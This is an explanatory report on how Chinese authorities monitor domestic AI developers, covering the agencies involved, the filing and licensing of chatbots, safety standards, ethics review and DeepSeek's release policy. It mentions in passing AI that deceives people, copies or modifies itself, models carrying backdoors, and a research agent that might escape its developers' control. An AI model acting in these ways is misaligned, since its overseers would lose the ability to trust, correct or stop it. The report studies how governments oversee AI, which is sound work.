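# How the Chinese state keeps track of its own AI developers

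## What a government can know about an AI developer, and who does the watching in China

Dozens of Chinese companies and institutes train their own AI models, and the party-state (the government and the Communist Party that directs it) gathers information about them through several channels. Developers file their algorithms and chatbots with the internet regulator. Some have an in-house Party branch or a state fund as a shareholder. Officials review foreign takeovers and purchases of foreign chips, and in October 2026 the commerce ministry opened an export register. Democratic governments use rather different methods to learn what their developers are doing. Does the Chinese state know more about its developers' progress than democratic governments know about theirs?

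Visibility is what a government knows about a developer, while control is its power to make the developer obey, and a state can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025 and matched the best American systems, China's leaders were "seemingly surprised", according to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Yet the authorities of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were soon reportedly screening its investors and telling headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports.

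### Four levels of knowledge

A government may know a great deal about a developer's products and next to nothing about its research. Its knowledge can reach four levels:

1. How a released service behaves. Anyone with an account can find out whether a chatbot will discuss Taiwan or Tiananmen. The internet regulator checks such things systematically, and its audits, according to the Carnegie Endowment, concentrate on answers to politically sensitive questions.
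2. How a model was built, with what data, chips and staff. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, notes. Nobody could work that out from the model's answers. Someone has to disclose it, or see the invoices.
3. What unreleased models can do. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from the Beijing company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, a finding that the US House Homeland Security Committee cited in a report that November. By then anyone could download the model. A government with knowledge at this level would have learned of the ability while the model was still inside the company.
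4. How fast research is moving, including how much of it AI does. Suppose that experiments which took a team of engineers a month last spring now take a week, because AI agents write the code and run the tests. Such a fact may appear in a developer's internal statistics and nowhere else.

When people did nearly all the research and companies released their best models soon after finishing them, the first two levels were a fair guide to the others. They become a worse guide once a developer uses its own models to help build the next ones. If a company holds each model back for six months, officials who study only released products are six months behind. If AI doubles the pace of research, those officials miss twice as much progress in the same six months, and the model they cannot see is one of the causes of the speed-up.

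Counting chips is also less useful than it was. Automated research may lead to more efficient training methods, so the same hardware could produce a stronger model than last year's experience would suggest. A chip count still has some value, since no company can run experiments on hardware it does not have, but it gives only a rough upper limit on what the company might be doing.

### The developers

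Four of the main developers are established internet companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models through its cloud subsidiary. It invested 126 billion yuan (about €15 billion) in the year to March 2026, much of it in cloud computing and data centres, according to the Bank of Finland's BOFIT *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026). ByteDance, which created TikTok, earns the most from AI. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) attributes $4 billion of the six firms' $11 billion to ByteDance, compared with a combined $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hy models and nearly tripled its investment in the second quarter of 2026. Baidu, the search company, was early to release a chatbot, Ernie, in 2023, but MiniMax, a younger rival, has since briefly overtaken it in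 market value.

The other four are start-ups:

- DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. In one week of October 2026 its V4.1 Flash was the most heavily used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, as Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported for the state-run Global Times. Later that month Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL*, described a company close to one of the sector's larger fundraisings.
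- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and is now a listed company. Fortune (2026) put its annual revenue at 724 million yuan and its losses at 4.7 billion.
- Moonshot makes the Kimi models. It reached a valuation of about $50 billion and hopes to list in Hong Kong early in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*.
- MiniMax is listed as well, and by April 2026 its shares had risen more than 470 per cent above their issue price.

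China has more AI developers than these eight. Gul describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies, whereas in China dozens produce competitive models, and they come from unlikely places. Even the list of leaders is open to dispute. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) counted seven leading Chinese developers and left out ByteDance, which has the highest estimated AI revenue. Chinese officials therefore have many more companies to watch than American officials do, and the next important one may be a business that no technology regulator thinks of as an AI developer.

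### The agencies

No single Chinese agency supervises AI developers. Each of the bodies below meets them in the course of some other job.

| Body | Business with AI developers | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet; runs the filing of algorithms and generative models | The Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Regulates industry, including telecoms and electronics | State Council (the cabinet) |
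| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Runs export controls and the October 2026 export register | State Council |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; houses the office for security review of foreign investment | State Council |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Sets research policy and funds research | State Council |
| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police, including cybercrime work | State Council; the Party's national security leadership on security matters |
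| Ministry of State Security | Runs civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence | State Council; the Party's national security leadership on security matters |
| Provincial governments | Deal with the companies on their territory from day to day | The State Council and their provincial Party committee |

The CAC looks like a government regulator, but it shares its staff and offices with the secretariat of a Party commission. Draft rules from 2019, translated by the law firm Covington in *Measures for Data Security Management* (2019), placed the cyberspace authorities "under the leadership" of that commission. The legislative tracker NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the commission's office as a principal drafter of the law that the CAC enforces. At least on paper, then, the CAC can pass what it learns to the Party's leaders through few intermediaries.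 The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* explains that military intelligence organs report separately, and only to whomever the Central Military Commission directs.

These bodies also compete. The science ministry led on AI after the 2017 national plan but fell to second behind the CAC from 2020. The NDRC then gained influence when the economy weakened, and was the second of seven agencies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC. According to the Carnegie Endowment, signature order matters in Chinese government because budgets and careers depend on it. Competing agencies have some reason to keep what they know to themselves. It is hard to establish from outside whether they withhold information about AI developers from one another, but the NDRC may not know everything the CAC knows.

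### The power to demand information

Besides the rules written for AI, three general laws allow officials to demand information from companies of any kind.

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is the most sweeping of these laws. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require any organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to a summary by the legal website China Justice Observer. Article 16 allows their officers, with the right papers, to enter restricted premises, question people and take away files. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days in detention or a criminal charge.

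Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended", and it is unclear how far they apply to an AI laboratory. Under Article 2, one purpose of intelligence work is to inform major national decisions, which would cover almost any question about a developer. But Article 11 limits what the agencies are to collect to information about harmful acts by foreigners or by people working with or for them. That does not obviously include how fast a Hangzhou company is improving its models.

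Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in DigiChina's translation, lets the police and state security obtain data "as necessary to safeguard national security or investigate crimes", and the holders of the data must cooperate. Officials must first go through "strict approval procedures", though the law leaves the details to other state rules. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* describes the draft of this article as a possible step towards limiting the intelligence law. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so a training log or internal test results would qualify.

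A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, at most about $74,000. Zhipu's reported annual loss was more than nine thousand times the maximum, so if developers comply, it is unlikely to be because they fear the fine. Developers also need the state's permission to operate, which gives officials far more leverage than the fine does.

The Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", which include any company running an online chatbot. CSET's translation of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives the text in force since 1 January 2026. Operators must provide "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security (Article 30) and cooperate with inspections by the cyberspace authorities (Article 51). Officials at provincial level or above may call in the head of a company for an interview if they find a serious security risk (Article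 58).

The amendment also added an article on AI, Article 20, which commits the state to supporting research and computing power and to strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment". It does not require developers to report anything. Under Article 32, officials may use information they obtain through cybersecurity work "solely for the needs of safeguarding cybersecurity". On a strict reading, a CAC inspector who learned of a research breakthrough this way could not tell the NDRC about it for use in economic planning, though officials may read the article more loosely.

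Published commentary on these laws includes no named case of an agency demanding model weights, test results or research plans from an AI developer. The known contacts are of other kinds, such as the CAC's audits of chatbot answers and the reported restrictions on DeepSeek, and the Carnegie Endowment does not trace either to the articles above. The lack of named cases is weak evidence that no such demands have been made, because the intelligence law punishes people who leak secrets of intelligence work, and a company that had received a demand could hardly announce it.

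A more basic difficulty with these powers is that an official has to know what to ask for. A state security officer could use Article 14 to get a full account of an unreleased model, but only after someone had suspected that the model existed and understood why it mattered. For visibility at levels 3 and 4, a duty to report regularly, or a person inside the company who volunteers information, may be more useful than an unlimited right to ask questions.

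### The evidence

The strongest evidence about what the Chinese state knows is its published rules. They show which documents a company must submit, to which office and when, but not whether anyone there reads and understands them. Lawyers who guide companies through the procedures can explain some of how they work in practice, because they hear the regulator's questions, but they don't see the memo the regulator writes afterwards.

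Company records often reveal what a developer has not announced. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had published no details of its latest funding round when updated registration records listed the investors in November 2026, among them the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. Such records show who owns a share, but not what the owner learns about the research. Nearly everything known about informal pressure, such as the surrendered passports, comes from leaks to reporters, usually from anonymous sources, and other outsiders can seldom confirm it.

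Some researchers study the developers directly. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* examined six companies' advertisements and found that the companies still rely on Nvidia chips while exploring domestic ones. This is level 2 knowledge, and a ministry in Beijing could collect it the same way.

Outsiders see little of the reporting inside the party-state, whether from a provincial office to a ministry or from a commission's staff to the top leaders. They have to infer what officials know from what companies must submit and how leaders behave, and either can mislead. They may overestimate what the state knows if nobody reads a filing, or underestimate it if a founder briefs a minister over dinner and leaves no record. Foreign governments may have better sources. The House Homeland Security Committee drew on classified briefings for its November report, which has a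 classified annex.

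## Filing algorithms and generative models with the internet regulator

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the CAC, which involves submitting many documents and letting officials test the model. The procedure grew out of an older, much less demanding one that the CAC designed for algorithms that choose the next video in a feed or the next product in a shopping app.

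### The algorithm registry

The registry opened in March 2022 under rules for recommendation algorithms. Article 24 of those rules applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning they could sway what many people think or get them to act together. The provider must file within ten working days of starting the service, so officials could learn of a new algorithm two weeks after its users do. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Article 27 also requires a security assessment.

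According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou municipal government's filing guide for local companies, officials check a company's identity before they look at its algorithm. The company then submits four documents: a pledge, a description of how it meets its responsibility for the algorithm's security, the self-assessment report and the text for publication. The public sees only a filing number and the last document, which covers the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs, and where and why the company uses it.

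Even local officials seem to have been unsure who must file. The Guangzhou guide applies the filing requirement to every company that uses recommendation technology, but someone left a comment in the margin quoting the narrower wording of Article 24.

In late 2022 the authorities issued similar rules for "deep synthesis", a term that covers most of what people now call generative AI. These rules also required companies to file, but separated those that run a service from those that supply the technology behind it, so one model can have two filings. Baidu filed Ernie once as a service provider, for its app and website, and again as a technology supplier, for the products it sells to businesses.

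Article 17 of the July 2023 generative AI measures requires providers of generative services that could sway the public to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The measures appeared to add little, and a company reading this article could reasonably have expected to fill in the same online form as before.

### Two procedures, and a shortcut

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews from April to June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing. The lawyers described a system that is "dual" in practice. A company still files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If its product is generative and open to the public, officials then put the model through a much harder procedure, with several rounds of testing.

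No regulation fully describes this second procedure. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer said. Lawyers called the procedure "generative AI large model filing", a name the CAC did not use at the time of the interviews. The only official hint of a separate procedure was that the CAC listed successful generative filings separately.

Companies follow a simpler process if their application calls an already filed model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. They register the application with the local cyberspace office and, under the Guangzhou guide, do not have to submit a safety assessment report.

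| Procedure | Applies to | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation and deep synthesis algorithms that could sway the public | Check documents in an online system |
| Generative model filing | Generative services open to the public | Review documents and test the model before launch, first in the province and then in Beijing |
| Registration | Applications that call a filed model directly | Review a shorter set of documents in the local office |

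The procedure could have involved the police as well, because a draft of the 2023 measures referred to a 2018 security assessment in which public security officials took part. The final version dropped the reference, and according to Bit Wise the CAC became the only agency responsible for enforcement. Developers therefore disclose information to the CAC in their filings, and other ministries have to ask for it.

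### How a model gets its number

The lawyers' accounts and the Guangzhou guide fit together well enough to reconstruct the heavier procedure:

1. The company contacts the cyberspace office of its home province and collects the filing form.
2. It assesses its own model and assembles the documents. They include the safety assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
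3. It creates test accounts for officials. Some of the accounts have the company's content filters switched on and others have them switched off.
4. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to change. The company corrects its documents or retunes the model with further training, then submits again.
5. The central CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review of its own. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number. If not, the company has to start again.
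6. The company launches the service and displays the model's name and number where users can see them.

The lawyers disagreed about whether companies start the procedure themselves or wait for a request from the CAC, and about whether provincial offices test models or merely forward the papers. According to the guide, companies in Guangdong start the procedure themselves, and officials at both the provincial and national levels test the models. Other provinces may do it differently.

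The unfiltered test accounts on the list let officials see what a model produces by itself. Users of a commercial chatbot cannot easily tell, because it usually comes with separate software that screens questions and answers. Weeks before the public had access, officials could, for instance, ask the model to find a flaw in a banking program and write the code to exploit it. That would give them knowledge at level 3, the abilities of an unreleased model.

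There is little sign that officials use the accounts this way. The CAC does not publish its tests, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that they would focus on content security, meaning control of what the chatbot says. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other institutions, which they did not name. If so, the people who know most about how a model behaved in testing may not be officials.

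Contact between developers and the CAC appears to continue after launch. Bit Wise compares it to the CAC's relationship with traditional online content platforms. So a developer that has been through filing may have an official who knows its product and can call about it.

### A hypothetical chatbot takes the test

The self-assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates it into English. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, alongside universities, state standards bodies and a research institute of the police ministry.

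The standard names 31 risks. Eight fall under socialist core values, from subversion and separatism to pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 concern commercial violations, individual rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to launch Heron, a Chinese-language text chatbot. Before collecting training text from a source, it must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Heron's engineers sample 500 pages of a popular forum, find such content on 31 of them (6.2 per cent) and leave the forum out. After collecting text from the sources that pass, they sample it again.

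Next the company must prepare at least 10,000 blocked keywords and three banks of questions: 2,000 that might draw out any of the 31 risks, 500 that Heron should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Then it draws samples and counts the results. The figures in the second column come from the standard, and those in the third are invented.

| Test | Requirement | Heron's first attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
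| Keyword list | At least 10,000, with 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination | 11,500, but only 140 on separatism | Fail |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 96 per cent acceptable in a sample of 4,000 | 3,868 acceptable (96.7 per cent) | Pass |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 98 per cent acceptable in a tenth of the data | 98.4 per cent | Pass |
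| Answers, checked by people | At least 90 per cent acceptable out of 1,000 | 926 acceptable (92.6 per cent) | Pass |
| Answers, checked by software | At least 90 per cent acceptable out of 1,000 | 910 acceptable (91 per cent) | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | Refuses at least 95 per cent of 300 | Refuses 291 (97 per cent) | Pass |
| Questions it should answer | Refuses no more than 5 per cent of 300 | Refuses 27 (9 per cent) | Fail |

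The keyword list is easy to fix by adding 60 words. The refusals are harder to fix because Heron refused too many of the questions it should answer. These include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by training its chatbot to avoid politics altogether. The engineers retune Heron to refuse less often. It now refuses only 12 of the harmless questions (4 per cent), but only 282 of the forbidden ones (94 per cent), so it fails again. On the third attempt it refuses 14 harmless questions and 287 forbidden ones, and passes both tests.

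Some of these thresholds are lenient. Heron passed the test of its answers even though 74 out of 1,000 were unacceptable. The company also writes its own questions and could make them easy, which is presumably one reason officials also run tests. Most of the figures come from an appendix marked "for reference", so an official may be able to accept slightly less or ask for more. CSET questions how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter demands when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

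These tests hardly measure ability, which is their main weakness for a government trying to follow AI progress. A mediocre chatbot and the most capable model in China could both refuse 287 of 300 questions, and their assessment reports might look much the same.

### What the 2025 standard left out

The standard developed from a technical document that the same committee published in February 2024, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The main thresholds are the same, but some tests are stricter. Under the 2024 document, a company drew one sample of 4,000 items from all its training data. It now draws 4,000 for each type of data, so a model trained on text and images needs 8,000. Companies must also check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. If a model runs on a phone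 or another device, the device must keep safety logs and be able to upload or export them.

The 2025 text omits two other requirements. In 2024, three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an in-house assessment, and a company building on someone else's foundation model had to choose one that was on file with the authorities. The lighter registration route, however, is still open only to applications that use a filed model.

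The 2024 document also required companies to assess the supply chain for the chips, software and computing power they used for training, especially whether supplies were stable. Companies had to cover this clause in their assessment and include the evidence in the report. A developer that followed the document faithfully would have told the CAC something about which chips it relied on and how easily it could lose them. This is level 2 knowledge, and it has some value to a government worried about American export controls. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

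The 2025 standard also drops a clause on long-term risks, a change that is probably less alarming than it looks. The 2024 clause required companies to "pay close attention" to these risks, including AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the clause was in the general provisions, and the assessment had to cover only the later chapters, so a company could comply without reporting any test results on these dangers. Dropping the clause removed a warning to developers but hardly reduced the information the CAC receives.

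### Chips, architecture and dangerous abilities

The Guangzhou guide lists the information that companies provide in a filing: the basic facts, the functions of the service, the algorithm's mechanism, the training data, content moderation, download links, test accounts, and descriptions of the company and its product.

The filing requirements cover training data most thoroughly. Under the standard, an assessor checks where the data came from, whether the company had permission to use it and how the company combined Chinese and foreign material. The model's architecture, the basic design of its neural network, probably appears in outline under the algorithm's mechanism. Neither the guide nor the standard mentions the amount of computation used in training or includes a test for dangerous abilities such as hacking or help with weapons. The guide's list ends with "etc.", so the form may contain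 more items, and officials can ask for information that isn't on it.

A registration form can easily include questions about computing power. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering AI models developed on campus, has fields for the number and manufacturer of the training chips, the architecture and the software framework. Teams that rent computing power must name the supplier, state whether it is private, foreign or state-owned, and give the province or country where the servers are. Teams must also report the amount of training text in tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and list every foreign open-source dataset. Projects still in development must also be registered, with an expected release date.

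The form has no stated connection to the CAC's procedure, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the university sees the answers. It covers models at an earlier stage than the filing does and collects more detail about hardware, all from the university's own researchers.

### A formality or a licence?

Scholars disagree about whether the heavier procedure amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI companies merely had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that regulators had begun to treat the procedure "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Bit Wise quotes both and takes a position closer to that of Sheehan, who had commented on a draft of the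 article.

The text of the law supports Zhang, because Article 17 uses the term "filing" and refers back to rules under which companies file after launch. But in the lawyers' experience in 2024, officials tested models before launch and could keep them off the market, which supports Sheehan. Both scholars may have described real cases accurately, since the lawyers emphasised that the procedure kept changing and that one company's experience might differ from another's a few months later.

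Later evidence supports Sheehan. The Guangzhou guide calls the provincial stage *shenpi*, "approval", and a company whose model fails the central review has to file again. In February 2026 Beijing officials announced that filing now took companies two months on average, an improvement they credited to one-to-one guidance for applicants (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Mere notification would not take two months or require such guidance. For public chatbots, filing is in practice a licensing procedure, while the registration of applications is closer to a formality.

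Requiring a licence can give officials a good deal of information. The fines in China's data law are trivial for a large developer, but waiting several extra months to launch a new chatbot is a serious setback. A company waiting for its filing number therefore has good reason to answer officials' questions, even those that aren't on any form.

Officials may not want to ask many such questions. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and lower the cost to companies. Local governments have started to treat filings as an economic achievement. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the Beijing municipal government celebrated more than 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the national total. Officials in cities competing for first place may prefer to help models through the filing process rather than investigate what they can do.

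### The numbers

The CAC publishes lists of the services that complete the procedure. By August 2024 there were 190, according to Bit Wise. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, implying 302 a year earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers the first two months of 2026. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives a total of 988 by 30 June. The latest count is in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November.

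| Date | Generative services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Officials must have a lot to review. If each of the 133 services filed in September and October met the standard's minimums, their files contained at least 1.3 million blocked keywords and about 400,000 test questions. In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering full reviews only for high-risk models.

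The totals don't reliably show how many developers, or even models, there are, because companies file services. For example, Apple completed filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline accompanying Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

The CAC publishes no figures for failed attempts. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had completed filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 belonged to academic institutions that may never have intended to offer them to the public. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts its model and tries again, sometimes for a long time. Unlike outsiders, the regulator has seen which companies struggled and how their models behaved before they were adjusted.

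### What falls outside

The 2025 standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, and the filing duty covers only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A model that a company uses only internally does not serve the public, so the company does not have to file it. A developer could train a powerful model and have its own engineers use it for a year to write code and run experiments, without giving the CAC any documents or test accounts.

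Research models are exempt for the same reason until someone offers them to the public, though a separate ethics review covers some research earlier. Products sold only to businesses should also be exempt, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials read "public" broadly and sometimes include them. It is unclear whether a company that only posts an open-weight model for download counts as a provider, because the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface. Developers that also run a public chatbot in China will still have to file the chatbot.

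Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch abroad while waiting for a result in China, or focus on business customers to avoid the harder procedure. Paying customers could then be using a model before the CAC had finished testing it, or without any CAC test.

New versions of filed models may be the largest gap in the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) records of public products. Article 17 obliges companies to update their filings, and the standard requires them to repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important upgrade, but not to send the CAC the result. Chinese developers release new versions every few months, yet the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026. Some companies may file a new version as a new service, and others may tell their contact at the provincial office. But if most upgrades go unreported, the CAC's file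 on a leading chatbot may describe a model that the company replaced long ago.

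## Ethics review, the rule that reaches research before release

A company that never offers a model to the public does not have to file it with the CAC, but it may still need an ethics committee's permission to develop it. As in medical trials, researchers describe what they intend to do, and a committee decides whether they may begin. In principle, officials could learn of a model before anyone has trained it.

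### Who needs a committee

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) have applied to all fields of research since 1 December 2023. The ministry issued them with nine other bodies, including MIIT and a committee of the Central Military Commission, but not the CAC. The measures cover work with human subjects or laboratory animals, and any other research or development that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

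Article 4 requires an organisation working in a field such as medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. The measures do not define "sensitive", so an AI developer has some room to decide that it does not need a committee.

The committee must have at least seven members, including people with a background in ethics or law and people from other organisations. The company provides the committee's staff, offices and funding. Members may not disclose technical secrets without permission, so the outside members are not supposed to act as government informants.

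The head of a project applies to the committee, which normally has 30 days to decide. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present. After approving a project, the committee generally reviews it at least once a year.

### Which projects need a second review

Some projects also have to go before a panel of outside experts organised by the government. The 2023 measures list seven kinds of research that need this second review. Four are biomedical, such as altering human germ cells, and the other three involve AI:

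- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The company's own committee decides whether a project is on the list. If it is, and the committee approves it, the company applies to the provincial authorities or the responsible ministry. They convene at least five respected specialists in the field, along with experts in areas such as ethics and law, to judge whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and followed the rules. The authorities or ministry normally reply within 30 days.

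Companies must also register some information on a national platform, which the science ministry is responsible for building.

| Information | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan, risk assessment and other application papers | Before the work starts | The company's own committee |
| The committee's members, charter and working rules | Within 30 days of setting it up | National platform |
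| Listed projects: the application papers and the committee's opinion | After the committee's first approval | Provincial authorities or a ministry |
| Listed projects: the research plan and the state of both reviews | Within 30 days of final approval | National platform |
| Report on the committee's work and the progress of listed projects | By 31 March each year | National platform |

If a project isn't on the list, the state may hear nothing about it beyond what the committee includes in its annual report.

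### The AI measures of April 2026

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and ten other bodies, this time including the CAC, invited comments on a version specifically for AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The final text followed on 3 April 2026 and took effect immediately, although it has "trial" in its title, as the 2023 measures do. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial English translation.

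The final version keeps the three AI categories and the reporting deadlines of 2023. It differs from the draft in several ways:

- **Committees.** The draft required one from every organisation with the means to set it up. The final text refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which covers only "sensitive" research. Geopolitechs' commentary says that all companies developing AI need a committee, but the text does not go that far.
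- **Misuse.** The draft told applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final version mentions only risks from the expected application. A company developing a programming assistant could therefore leave out what a criminal might do with it.
- **Privacy.** The final version adds privacy protection to the points that a committee must examine.
- **Service centres.** Organisations without a suitable committee can send projects to an outside centre. Under the final version, the same centre may not carry out both the first and second reviews of a project.

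An application under the AI measures has to describe the research plan, the staff, the sources of funding, how the algorithm works, where the data comes from and how the company will test the result. The application therefore records a good deal of level 2 knowledge before the project begins. The list of required information does not include chips or the amount of computation. The application goes to the company's committee or a service centre, and officials receive it only if the project needs a second review.

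The science ministry coordinates ethics supervision across all fields, while MIIT leads on AI. Article 30 requires the science ministry and other departments to share the registered information, whereas ministries must ask to see a CAC filing. The large state-owned companies directly under the central government apply to a ministry for the second review, and all other companies apply to their province, so DeepSeek would apply in Zhejiang.

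### Two invented projects and a chatbot

Suppose the start-up behind Heron, the invented chatbot, plans two projects and applies to its ethics committee on 1 June. One is a system that adjusts drug doses in intensive care without asking a doctor. The other is an AI agent that designs and runs the company's experiments.

The dosing system is on the list. If the committee takes its full 30 days, it approves the project on 1 July. The company applies to the province the same day, so provincial officials know about the system before anyone has built it. The company has the panel's answer by 31 July. The committee makes its final decision a few days later, and the research plan is on the national platform by early September. The first progress report is due the following March.

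The agent is harder to classify. It does not influence public opinion or integrate with a human, and the company can argue that running experiments on a server puts nobody's safety or health at risk. If the committee agrees, the research plan does not leave the company. Yet the agent matters most for level 4 knowledge, because it could speed up all the other projects. An official who knew about it might well consider it a safety risk if it could escape its developers' control.

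Chatbots are probably on the list, because they can sway public opinion. But under Article 26 a company may skip the expert panel if its product is subject to a filing or approval that already covers ethics. MIIT's science and technology department said in a trade newspaper that this would reduce the burden on companies. If the CAC's filing qualifies, the province never receives the application, and officials first examine the chatbot shortly before launch. The company should still have to register its research plan on the national platform, since Article 26 waives only the panel.

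### The only general rule on unfinished work?

The ethics measures require companies in general to report on work that has no product yet. By contrast, the CAC's filing covers only public services, Peking University's form applies only on its own campus, and the intelligence and data laws require no regular reports.

Any AI research that may pose ethical risks needs a review, but companies must send the government a research plan for only three kinds of AI project, and the company's own committee first decides whether a project is one of them. The plan describes what the company intends to do. The measures also require progress reports on listed projects but do not specify that these include test results, so officials could know about a project for months without learning how capable the model has become.

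### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether a new model is safe to release. The Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reports in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) that the company calls the policy an internal framework. The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer a model, change it or shut it down (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

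In each area, DeepSeek compares its unreleased model with the strongest open-weight model and with the best model available only through a controlled channel, such as an API. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the three resulting tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
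| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines, a written internal record, and the ethics committee's approval |

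A model that is poor at chemistry but better at hacking than any model people can download would be L1 for chemical risks and L2 for cyberattacks, so it would need the committee's approval. A model's tier also depends on what competitors release. If a rival released a stronger hacking model the next day, DeepSeek's model could drop to L1 without becoming any safer.

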